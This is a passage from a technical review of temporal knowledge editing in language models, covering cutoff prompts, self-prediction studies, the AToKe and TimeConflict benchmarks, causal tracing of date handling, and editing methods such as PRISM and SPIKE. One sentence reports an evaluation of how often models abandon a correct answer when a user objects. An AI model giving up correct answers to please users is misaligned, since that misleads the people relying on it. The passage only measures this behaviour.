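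The papers also use "reasoning" to mean different things. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while Asai and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. A model trained to reason may check its intermediate steps against the cutoff, whereas GPT-4o, when prompted this way, may state the fact it recalls most easily. Running DeepSeek-R1 on the filtered questions with Hard scoring would show how much of its advantage remains.

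Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, report a less favourable result for reasoning models. They gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before any of the models' training data ended. The other 276 questions were resolved after all the models' training data ended, so no model could know their outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast equally well on both sets.

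Li and colleagues measured forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The cutoff prompt closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, the category that would include a change of president. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If they are right, cutoff prompts work worst for the famous facts that are convenient for testing edits.

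The remaining gap was larger for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064). When the models also wrote out their reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet an automated audit found no reference to later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' written explanations.

Two checks make it unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. Human forecasters scored about the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243). On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models performed similarly on questions about events after both models' training data ended.

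These findings can be consistent with the high Counterfactual scores of reasoning models. In a multiple-choice test, a model can identify and choose the option that fits the cutoff even though it has learned the real outcome. A probability estimate is more sensitive to that information, which can raise or lower the estimate without changing which outcome the model rates most likely.

*Fake Date Tests* (2026) found a similar pattern in economic forecasts. Given statistics from May 2021, every model predicted higher GDP growth under the real date than under a fake one. In a manual check, sampled responses contained almost no direct references to later events, but the paper does not rule out that the models used such knowledge implicitly. A new fact may therefore still affect an edited model's answer when the model answers as of an earlier date and never mentions the fact.

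### Models with a real cutoff

Some models have a real historical knowledge cutoff and don't need to role-play one. TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) distinguishes such models from modern ones that only role-play a historical cutoff.

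A model with a real cutoff can also predict later outcomes somewhat better than chance. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past GDP outcomes and gave them only a date. Some of the models were trained only on text from before a fixed date, so they could not have learned the outcomes. They still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they had learned general expectations about dates and eras. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the right baseline is a model with no memory of the outcomes, not chance.

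A model whose training data ended in 2019 could not know who was president in 2022, but it might guess Biden, who was already a leading candidate. Its rate of correct guesses would be a fairer baseline than zero for measuring an edited model's recall. The two models should also be about equally capable, since a small historical model might answer badly for reasons unrelated to its cutoff.

### Answering as an older version

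The instruction "Answer as you would have before your last update" supplies neither a date nor a fact, so a model whose weights have changed must infer its earlier answer from something else. If it knows roughly when the update happened, it can answer as of that date, but the instruction then has the same weaknesses as a cutoff prompt. The model may also have learned about earlier versions from its training data, which could include release notes, users' complaints about wrong answers, or old conversations labelled with a model's name. Or the old association may survive in the weights, and the instruction's wording may be enough to retrieve it.

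How much these sources help depends on whether the edit updates a fact or corrects an error. After an update from Biden to Trump, the model can answer "Biden" from the date alone and needs no information about itself. A date doesn't help with the correction from Sydney to Canberra, because Canberra has been the capital for as long as language models have existed. To answer "Sydney", the model needs a record of its old error, a surviving trace of it, or a good guess about which mistakes language models tend to make. Corrections therefore better test whether a model can describe its predecessor.

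No one appears to have published an experiment that compares a model's account of its predecessor's answers with those of a saved copy. The closest evidence is on whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to answer questions about its own hypothetical responses, such as which second character it would write when completing a given sentence. They then changed its behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training it to predict itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

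Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection. They speculate that the model internally simulates its response to the prompt and then reads off the property it was asked about. If so, the same process would produce the new answer after an edit, and a model asked to answer as its older version would have to override it. The 21.7% figure doesn't measure how well a model can do that, because the questions were about its current behaviour.

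They also found that predicting a different model is harder. After training on examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, GPT-4o predicted that model correctly 31.8% of the time, compared with 48.5% for Llama's predictions of itself. An earlier version of a model is also a different model, but it is so similar that, for most questions, the current model's own answer is the best prediction of the earlier version's. A fair test therefore has to use questions on which the two versions disagree.

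*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is more sceptical about self-knowledge. It asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with what they did (0.24). When the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The models seemed to be describing the usual behaviour of AI assistants rather than their own.

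When Blandfort and Pawar finetuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B changed the most, and its description of itself afterwards partly matched how it had behaved before. It could describe its earlier version to that extent because the training data recorded that version's behaviour, whereas an ordinary edit includes no such record.

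These predictions concern general tendencies, whereas a question about an edited fact concerns a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that training like that used by Binder and colleagues raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts from 45.8% to 73.6%, but hardly improved its predictions of its tendencies. So a model that predicts its tendencies poorly might still be able to learn to predict how an older version would have answered a particular question.

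Comparing the model with AI agents in general would also help in a test of edited facts. An experimenter could ask both "What would you have answered before your last update?" and "What would a typical language model have answered in 2023?" If the model answers "Sydney" equally often to both questions, it is probably guessing at a common mistake rather than recalling its own.

An experimenter who has saved the original model could also let the edited model question it. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a model questions a fresh instance of another model before trying to imitate it. The conversation would have to avoid the edited fact, or the edited model could just copy the answer. The edited model could still infer that the original would name Sydney as the capital of Australia if, say, the original had named Toronto as the capital of Canada and Istanbul as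 the capital of Turkey.

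## What happens to questions about the past after an ordinary edit?

An ordinary edit adds the new fact but does nothing to preserve the old one. Yin and colleagues introduced AToKe, the first benchmark to measure the consequences, alongside their distinction between correction and updating. Models edited this way could answer almost none of the benchmark's questions about the past.

### How AToKe works

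Yin and colleagues took facts with start and end dates from YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia, and linked facts with the same subject and relation into chains. The chain for the US presidency runs from Obama (2009–2017) through Trump (2017–2021) to Biden (from 2021). They began with 169,996 chains and dropped those that GPT-J, the model they planned to edit, had no knowledge of. This left 8,820 chains covering 13 relations, the most common being which team an athlete plays for. More than 90% of the chains contain two to five facts.

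In each chain, they treated the latest fact that GPT-J could recall as current. If the latest president it could name was Obama, the first edit changed the president to Trump. YAGO's facts end in 2022, so they also added an invented successor to the end of every chain so that even a newer model would have something to learn.

After a single edit from Obama to Trump, the benchmark asks several kinds of question and scores each by the percentage of correct answers.

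| Score | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current, explicit date (CES) | Who holds the position of President in the United States from 2017 to 2021? | Trump |
| Current, paraphrased (CES-P) | The same question in other words | Trump |
| Current, relative time (CRS) | Who is the current President of the United States? | Trump |
| Historical, explicit date (HES) | Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017? | Obama |
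| Historical, relative time (HRS) | Who was the President of the United States in the previous term? | Obama |

The edit optimizes the prompt used for CES, so CES-P is a fairer measure of whether the model learned the new fact. Yin and colleagues also put dates into the editing prompts, so the edits specified the period of the new fact and did not imply that Trump was president in 2010.

The tests covered ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a small network to turn an ordinary finetuning gradient into a more targeted change to the weights. A fourth method, finetuning with a limit on how far the weights can move, hardly learned the new facts (5.73 on CES).

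| Method | CES | CES-P | CRS | HES | HRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 97.01 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 92.23 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEND | 80.47 | 40.56 | 32.46 | 1.73 | 0.68 |

After ROME edited GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to nearly every question about the new period. It gave the old answer to about one in 40 questions that included a date from the earlier period.

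Another part of AToKe applies all the edits in a chain one after another. After ROME made these edits, GPT-J correctly answered only 0.26% of dated questions about the earlier facts. ROME had installed many of those facts itself, with a success rate of 98.85% at the time. So a later edit can displace answers that earlier edits installed, as well as those GPT-J learned in pretraining.

This fault is the opposite of leakage, because the old answer is missing where it would be correct. The same model can have both faults. Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J with real changes that occurred between 2021 and 2023, then cast doubt on the new answers. Their measure of reversion to the old answer reached 32.3 for ROME and 34.8 for MEMIT.

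### What GPT-J's age limits

GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to follow instructions. Its scores show how much an edit can damage historical recall, but they are a poor guide to how much historical recall a newer model would have before an edit.

Yin and colleagues report no scores for the unedited model. Their filter ensures that GPT-J could recall the old fact in some form, but not necessarily when asked the dated question they used after the edit. Huang and colleagues did test unedited models and found GPT-J weak on dated questions. On a version of CounterFact with dates added, it gave the old answer for the earlier date 28.0% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. On TimeConflict, their own benchmark of real changes, the figures were 7.4% and 15.7%. Part of the failure on AToKe may therefore predate the edit.

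The relative-time score (HRS) also measures forgetting less directly than HES does, because a model could remember Obama's presidency perfectly and still fail. Before the edit, GPT-J had Obama as the current president, so it would have had to name George W. Bush as the previous one. To answer "Obama" after the edit, it has to combine the new fact with the old one and put them in order.

An experiment on LLaMA-3 suggests that the loss is not specific to old models. Huang and colleagues computed a vector in the usual way, optimizing it only for the new answer, and inserted it at the subject's last token in layer 8 while the model read the prompt. On 100 records from the dated CounterFact, the model then gave the new answer to 100% of prompts with a later date and 97% of prompts with no date, but gave the old answer to only 2% of prompts with an earlier date. It gave the old answer to 92% of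 the earlier-date prompts without the vector and 82% with a random vector of similar size, so the drop comes from what the vector encodes and not from the disturbance alone.

### Where the date enters the computation

To find out why the date has so little effect after an edit, Huang and colleagues traced how an unedited LLaMA-3 uses it. They adapted the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts, which adds noise to a prompt and then restores one internal state at a time. Huang and colleagues used prompts with dates, and added noise to the subject's tokens in one set of runs and to the date's tokens in another.

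The indirect effect of a state is how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer in the noisy run. A large effect means that the state carries information that the noise destroyed. Huang and colleagues restored the whole state, only the output of the feed-forward layer, or only the output of the attention layer. They did this with two kinds of noise, which gave six maps, each averaged over 500 facts.

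When the noise was on the subject, the largest effect came from restoring the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token in layers 4 to 8, with a peak of 0.549 in layer 4. These are the layers that editing methods change in this model. When the noise was on the date, restoring the same outputs had almost no effect, which implies they carry little information about the date.

Huang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for the same subject under an earlier and a later date. At the subject's last token, the cosine similarity between the two states was at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The early layers therefore retrieve much the same information about the United States whether the prompt is about 2022 or 2026.

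Information about the date takes another route. Starting near layer 5, attention layers copy it to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The measured effect reached 0.356 in layer 10. Information about the subject arrives later, through attention in layer 16. The cosine similarity between the last-token states for the two dates first rises to about 0.82, as the shared information about the subject comes in, and then falls to about 0.70 in the upper layers. On this account, the model retrieves the subject first and then uses the date to choose among the answers.

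To check that the route matters, Huang and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the date in a model edited by their own method, which aims to keep both answers. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut the share of records on which the model got both dates right from 74% to 23%, while its score on undated prompts stayed at 76%. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15 changed nothing, although tracing had found the strongest flow of date information there. Huang and colleagues conclude that the essential transfer is complete by layer 8. Alternatively, the date may also reach the last token indirectly, through the words in between, which the block didn't cover.

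Only 533 records in TimeConflict qualified for the tracing, because LLaMA-3 first had to answer the dated prompt correctly. The findings therefore describe how the model uses dates when it succeeds, and may not hold for facts it recalls less reliably.

### Temporal heads

An attention layer contains many heads, which copy information between tokens in parallel. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for heads that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the right answer and kept only those above a threshold. They did this for facts from 1999, 2004 and 2009, such as who was president of South Korea, and for facts that don't change, such as the colour of a fruit's inside. In Llama-2-7B-chat, two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 18, appeared in almost all of the dated cases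 and in none of the timeless ones.

They then switched the heads off. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 29.7% to 25.6% on dated facts and from 61.8% to 61.7% on timeless facts. For presidents alone, it fell from 80.7% to 75.6%. The heads thus contribute to dated recall, but most of it remains without them, perhaps because other heads have a similar function.

When Park and colleagues switched off one head in Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, its average score on dated facts fell from 35.4% to 26.0%. Nearly all of this drop came from questions about national defence budgets, where the score fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. The average over the other six categories fell by less than one point, so the result is weaker than the overall average makes it look.

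The heads also respond, though more weakly, to dates expressed in words, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004". Park and colleagues could also change a dated answer without changing the weights. They recorded a head's output on prompts where the model was confident about a given year, then added it to the computation on a prompt where the model named the wrong person for that year. In one case, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct president. The head in layer 18 succeeded most often of those they tried.

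Park and colleagues infer from their own causal tracing that the model mainly fuses the date into its representation of the subject, treating "the subject in that year" almost as a separate entity. This appears to contradict the tracing on LLaMA-3. But the strongest effects they found were around layers 10 to 20, well above the layers that an edit changes, so both findings could be right if the date joins the subject's representation only after layer 8. Their experiment also restored the subject and the year together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

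A similar explanation might account for another mismatch. In a less detailed analysis of LLaMA-3, Park and colleagues found temporal heads in layers 18 and 23. Yet Huang and colleagues could block attention from the last token to the date in all layers from 16 up with hardly any loss. In Llama-2, the temporal heads link the date with the subject. If the heads in LLaMA-3 do the same, blocking the last token's attention to the date would not stop them.

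### Why one weight change affects both dates

Huang and colleagues turn the similarity between the subject's states into an argument about editing. A locate-then-edit method adds a change ΔW to a weight matrix. Let k_old and k_new be the subject's keys under an earlier and a later date. The edit adds ΔW k_old to the matrix's output under the earlier date and ΔW k_new under the later one. Since matrix multiplication is linear:

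ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old = ΔW (k_new − k_old)

The norm ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any vector, so:

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

At this point in the computation, the date can affect the matrix's output only through the key. If the keys for the two dates are nearly equal, the edit adds nearly the same vector for both, unless ΔW is very large.

For ROME, the size of the unwanted effect follows from its formula. The vector that it adds for any key k is:

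(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction is 1 when k is the edited key k*, and close to 1 when k differs from it only slightly. A prompt about 2022 therefore receives almost the full push towards the new answer. ROME also optimizes v* to produce the new answer after the same random lead-ins that it uses to compute k*, so that the edit doesn't depend on what comes before the subject. "It is June 2022" is also a lead-in, and ROME has no way to treat it differently.

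Only the words before the subject can change its key, so two prompts that differ only after the subject give it the same key. The right-hand side of the bound is then zero, and no ΔW can make the edited layers return different values for the subject. This applies to "Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?" and the same question about 2017 to 2021, which differ only in the dates at the end. The dated questions that Yin and colleagues give as examples for single edits have this form.

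Even then, the two questions can get different answers. The unedited model also retrieves roughly the same information about the subject under both dates, and later layers determine which answer it gives. After an ordinary edit, the date information still arrives, but the retrieved value promotes the new answer so strongly that the date seldom changes the outcome. This would explain why the vector optimized for the new answer alone left LLaMA-3 with only 2% of the old answers.

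### Is the limit a hard one?

Huang and colleagues describe the bound as a geometric limit and argue that no better optimizer or objective could overcome it. For identical keys, they are right about the value at the edited layer. For keys that merely resemble each other, the bound gives a price:

‖ΔW‖ ≥ ‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ / ‖k_new − k_old‖

An edit can still return two different values if ΔW is large enough. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.97) ≈ 0.24 of that length. At a cosine of 0.999, the difference would be 0.04, and ΔW would have to be about five times larger. A large ΔW is undesirable because it also changes the output for other subjects. The measured cosine is only a rough guide to how large ΔW must be, since it compares the model's hidden states, whereas the edited matrix multiplies a key that the feed-forward layer computes from them.

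Huang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by giving it the old and new facts as two separate edits, each with its own date. They used 1,000 records from the dated CounterFact, whose prompts put the date before the subject. In one record, William Hardy Wilson is an architect before 2027 and a journalist from 2027 onward. If the limit were hard and nothing later in the model could compensate for it, AlphaEdit should rarely get both answers right.

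| Model | New answer, later date | Old answer, earlier date | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 64.5% | 80.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 69.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 99.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AlphaEdit got both right for nearly half of the records on LLaMA-3. It almost never failed on GPT-J, and only the GPT-2 XL results were what we would expect from a hard limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's weak use of dates interacts with AlphaEdit's projection, but they don't test this. A first test would be to compare the keys under the two dates in each model.

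The failures on LLaMA-3 do show the two answers competing. When the edited model failed on a record, it almost always missed only one of the two answers. It missed the new answer on 35.5% of records, the old answer on 19.4%, and at least one of them on 53.2%, so it missed both on only 1.7%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, it would have missed both on about 7%.

AlphaEdit could have succeeded in two ways. It might have used the small difference between the keys to store two values, or it might have stored a single compromise that later layers read differently depending on the date. The formula for MEMIT, on which AlphaEdit builds, shows how a compromise could arise. Suppose two edits share a key k and ask for changes r_new and r_old. The formula then gives:

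Δk = (r_new + r_old) · q / (1 + 2q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

When q is large, this is close to the average of the two requested changes. An average might retain enough of both answers for the model to choose between them based on the date. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by recording what the edited layers return for the subject under each date, then swapping the two values. If the answers also swapped, the edit would have stored the dates separately.

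Success on both dates didn't carry over to undated prompts. AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 33.6% of them on LLaMA-3 and 43.0% on GPT-J. These scores are hard to interpret because, if the change is taken literally as happening in 2027, the old answer is still correct until then.

MEMIT's results on GPT-J suggest that keeping the old answer depends heavily on which facts the editor supplies. On AToKe, where MEMIT received only the new fact, the edited model gave the old answer to 2.22% of dated questions about the past. When Huang and colleagues supplied both the old and new facts, the figure was 81.0% on the dated CounterFact and 52.6% on the real changes in TimeConflict. The benchmarks differ in their facts and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit exactly, but it is too large to fit the view that changing the layers MEMIT edits must destroy the old answer.

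## Can an edit keep the old fact for its own period?

An editor who wants a model to remember Biden's presidency can write it into the edit. Yin and colleagues proposed this in METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective), an addition to existing editing methods. For the change from Biden to Trump, METO edits in both facts with their dates, and also trains the model to predict when each fact held. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*, list METO's AToKe scores beside those of ordinary single edits to GPT-J:

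| Method | New answer, later date | With METO | Old answer, earlier date | With METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 99.95 | 2.41 | 20.25 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 86.40 | 2.22 | 30.31 |
| MEND | 80.47 | 83.26 | 1.73 | 30.14 |

Historical recall rose at least eightfold, but GPT-J still missed more than two-thirds of the questions about the past. MEMIT recalled more of the past than ROME but lost 13 points on the present, possibly because the two methods write to the weights differently. The old and new facts share a key in AToKe's dated questions, so if ROME writes them one after the other, the later value replaces the earlier one, whereas MEMIT stores a value between them.

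GPT-J's weak knowledge of the old facts doesn't seem to be the main problem. In *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) kept only the AToKe items for which GPT-J answered every version of the historical question correctly and every version of the new one wrongly. Only 144 of 8,819 items remained, and historical accuracy on them was 29.86%, against 20.25% on the full set. Zhao and colleagues attribute both accuracy figures to their method, SPIKE, but the two scores they report for the full set are identical to those of ROME with METO. If the results are METO's, then ROME with METO failed on about 70% of the old facts that GPT-J had reliably known.

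### One vector for both answers

PRISM Edit, the method of Huang and colleagues, searches for a single value that the later layers can turn into either Biden or Trump depending on the date, rather than storing a separate value for each date. It uses the route from date to answer that causal tracing had found in the unedited model.

Let v₀ be the unedited model's internal state at the last token of the subject. PRISM searches for the best change δ to that state:

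δ* = argmin over δ of [L_new + λ_old · L_old + λ_bare · L_bare + Ω(δ)], and v* = v₀ + δ*

For the presidency, the three losses could be:

- L_new = −log P(Trump), after "In 2026, the president of the United States is"
- L_old = −log P(Biden), after "In 2022, the president of the United States was"
- L_bare = −log P(Trump), after "The president of the United States is"

Each loss is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The weights λ_old and λ_bare set how much the old date and the bare prompt count relative to the new date, and Ω penalizes large changes and side effects. Huang and colleagues set both weights to 2. The following invented probabilities show how the objective compares three candidate values, leaving out Ω:

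| Value at the subject | P(Trump), 2026 | P(Biden), 2022 | P(Trump), bare prompt | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 9.43 |
| Optimized for Trump alone | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 7.98 |
| Optimized for all three prompts | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

An ordinary edit's objective has no term for 2022, so it doesn't penalize the second row. Under PRISM's objective, that row is nearly as bad as no edit, because the loss on Biden is so large. PRISM finds v* with 25 steps of gradient descent, then writes it into layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA-3 with AlphaEdit's projection. It makes one write per changed fact, so the old and new facts don't compete for the same key.

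Huang and colleagues first inserted v* directly into LLaMA-3, as they had the vector optimized only for the new answer. With v*, the model answered all three prompts correctly for 98 of 100 records from the dated CounterFact, compared with one for the other vector.

Writing v* into the weights worked less well. On the same 100 records, the edited model answered both dated prompts correctly for 74. In 25 of the 26 failures, v* still worked when Huang and colleagues inserted it directly, so the fault was in how the weights were changed. They suggest that the formula for the weight change is too approximate, or that the 100 simultaneous edits interfered with one another. The model lost the new answer more often than the old one. In the failed cases, it still gave the old answer for the earlier date 69.2% of the time, but gave the new answer for the later date only 26.9% of the time.

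### The TimeConflict benchmark

Huang and colleagues built TimeConflict from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The dataset contains 22,708 changes across 24 relations, and every new fact begins after 1 January 2023. In one record, the mayor of Toronto changes from John Tory, who left office in February 2023, to Olivia Chow, who took over that July. The fictional version replaces Chow with Thomas Müller. The records give exact days, but the main experiments use only years.

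Employers, positions held and sports teams account for 72% of the records. In some of the other relations, a new fact doesn't really replace the old one. The 1,000 records in the main experiments include 40 about awards received, 49 about participants in an event and 10 about cast members. Winning a new award doesn't cancel an earlier one, so a model that names the earlier award hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

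An answer counts as correct only if the model generates the right name, which is stricter than comparing the probabilities of two names. Huang and colleagues' score for undated questions has the same name as AToKe's "current relative-time" score, but the two are not comparable. AToKe uses questions about who the "current" president is, whereas Huang and colleagues use a prompt that doesn't mention time.

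### Results on LLaMA-3

All figures are percentages of 1,000 records.

| Benchmark | Method | New answer, later date | Old answer, earlier date | Both right | New answer, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated CounterFact | Unedited | 1.1 | 48.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| | METO | 59.4 | 72.3 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 80.6 | 46.8 | 33.6 |
| | PRISM | 86.4 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| TimeConflict, real updates | Unedited | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
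| | METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| | PRISM | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |
| TimeConflict, fictional updates | Unedited | 1.6 | 15.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| | METO | 9.2 | 35.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 16.0 | 48.8 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| | PRISM | 36.0 | 60.2 | 22.8 | 37.4 |

PRISM did best on every measure. On real updates, it raised historical accuracy from 15.7% to 60.8%, so most of that recall must come from the edit, which taught the model old facts it could not previously produce. Saying that PRISM "preserves" history is therefore misleading.

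The methods compared with PRISM also received the old fact. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME received it as a second edit, and METO writes in both facts by design. AlphaEdit's 49.6% therefore doesn't show how much of the old memory survives when an editor supplies only the new fact.

ROME scored at most 0.1% on every measure, including the new answer for the later date. ROME handles one fact at a time, but Huang and colleagues applied the edits in sequence, and the accumulated changes probably left LLaMA-3 unable to answer at all. The low scores therefore don't show that ROME overwrote the old facts in particular.

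PRISM answered correctly for both dates much less often on fictional updates than on real ones (22.8% versus 37.4%). Its historical accuracy was almost the same on both, so the difference comes from the new answers. The fictional successors are random choices from other records with the same relation and can be implausible, such as a Thomas Müller running Toronto. The lower score therefore mainly reflects the difficulty of installing an unlikely fact.

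The results also suggest that the two answers compete less under PRISM than under AlphaEdit. If success on one date were independent of success on the other, PRISM would get both right on 36.0% of real updates (0.592 × 0.608), close to the actual 37.4%. AlphaEdit would get both right on 21.6%, but the actual figure was 19.4%. This comparison could miss some competition, because a fact that is easy for the model under one date is probably easy under the other too.

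On GPT-J, PRISM's advantage over AlphaEdit was mostly in undated prompts. PRISM got both dates right on 97.7% of real updates and AlphaEdit on 95.3%, but on undated prompts PRISM scored 91.2% and AlphaEdit 48.0%. PRISM had a loss term for undated prompts, whereas AlphaEdit received only dated edits. A fairer comparison would give AlphaEdit a third edit that installs the new answer without a date.

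None of these tests covers more than two periods. Trump was also president from 2017 to 2021, so the right answer for 2018 is Trump, not Biden. The dated CounterFact uses open-ended phrases such as "Prior to 2027" in its historical prompts. Training a model to answer "Biden" after "Before 2025" might make it answer wrongly about Trump's first term and Obama's presidency. PRISM's objective can include a loss for each period, but Huang and colleagues leave tests with more than two periods to future work.

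### The cost to the bare prompt

Huang and colleagues tried different loss weights on 100 real updates from TimeConflict, keeping the weight on the new date at 1.

| λ_old | λ_bare | New answer, later date | Old answer, earlier date | Both right | New answer, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76 | 67 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 0 | 73 | 77 | 61 | 39 |
| 3 | 0 | 64 | 78 | 56 | 36 |
| 1 | 1 | 79 | 60 | 47 | 78 |
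| 2 | 2 | 79 | 72 | 59 | 74 |

When the training objective had no loss term for bare prompts, raising the weight on the old fact from 1 to 2 increased historical accuracy from 67% to 77% but lowered bare-prompt accuracy from 45% to 39%. Raising the weight to 3 barely improved historical accuracy and lowered accuracy on the later date by nine points. A bare prompt contains no date for the later layers to use, so the answer presumably depends on which name v* makes more likely by default.

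With both weights at 2, historical accuracy was 72% and bare-prompt accuracy was 74%. Adding the bare-prompt loss lowered historical accuracy by five points and raised bare-prompt accuracy by 35. With only 100 records, a change of five or six points could easily be chance, but 35 points is too large to be chance.

These results don't show how many of the bare-prompt errors are leakage, because Huang and colleagues count only how often the model gives the new answer. With λ_old at 2 and no bare-prompt loss, the model missed the new answer on 61 of 100 bare prompts. It may often have given the old answer instead, since errors increased with the weight on the old fact. But it also missed the new answer on 27 prompts with a later date, so some edits may have failed, and the model may have named a third person, possibly the real successor when the update was fictional.

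The 61% is therefore an upper limit on leakage. The limit for PRISM's default settings is 38.3% on the 1,000 real updates. An experimenter could measure the actual rate by searching the same outputs for the old name, leaving out relations such as awards, where the old answer remains true.

### Leaving the past to the unedited model

SPIKE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each edit, it optimizes vectors for three positions in the prompt (the start date, the end date and the subject) and stores them in a table with the subject, relation and period. If a question matches an entry, SPIKE adds the vectors to the computation in a late layer. If it finds no entry for an exact date, it tries the month and then the year, and requires a closer match on the relation each time. If nothing matches, the unedited model answers.

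Zhao and colleagues tested SPIKE on GPT-J with their own benchmark, MTKE, which dates facts by year, month or day. When the old and new facts had dates of the same precision, SPIKE scored 84.37% on the new facts and 85.01% on the old ones. MEMIT with METO scored 85.43% on the new facts and 26.55% on the old ones. The unedited model would score close to 100% on the old facts, because Zhao and colleagues kept only those that GPT-J could already recall in several wordings. SPIKE therefore lost about 15 points even though the old facts were still in the weights. It may have applied some edits to questions about the past, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that loosening the date can make it ambiguous.

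Temple-MQA, the method of Cheng and colleagues, stores both facts with their dates in an external graph. A language model first turns the question into a subject, relation and period. The system then discards stored facts that don't fit the subject and period, and chooses the remaining fact closest in relation and type of answer. If none is close enough, the language model answers without using the graph. With every AToKe edit in the graph at once, Temple-MQA with GPT-J scored 97.95% on new facts and 97.25% on old ones. Two earlier memory systems without a date filter, MeLLo and PokeMQA, scored 48.19% and 62.49% on the old facts.

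This historical recall comes mainly from the graph. On another set of questions, Temple-MQA with GPT-3.5 answered about 82% of historical questions correctly when the graph contained the old facts, and 33% to 41% when it did not.

The date filter may also work less well on ordinary questions than on AToKe's. In Cheng and colleagues' formula, a stored fact passes only if its whole period lies within the period in the question. AToKe's questions state the full term, so the right fact passes. "Who is the president in June 2026?" covers a single month, and Trump's term began before that month. Taken literally, the formula would discard the fact about Trump and send the question to the unedited model, which would answer "Biden", though the software may use a looser rule. Cheng and colleagues didn't test questions with relative or implied dates, because their method needs an explicit date.

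Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights and applies one when the prompt closely matches a stored key. On real updates to LLaMA-3, GRACE got both dates right 93.5% of the time with the original wording, but on paraphrases and bare prompts it scored exactly the same as the unedited model.

### A character in place of a date

None of these papers tests whether a preserved fact also surfaces under role-play, and apparently no other work does either. The methods would probably behave differently. If the model is asked to play a present-day schoolteacher in Ohio, the question may contain no date for SPIKE to match, in which case the unedited model would answer "Biden", which would be leakage. GRACE could leak in the same way, because a role-play instruction changes the wording of the prompt.

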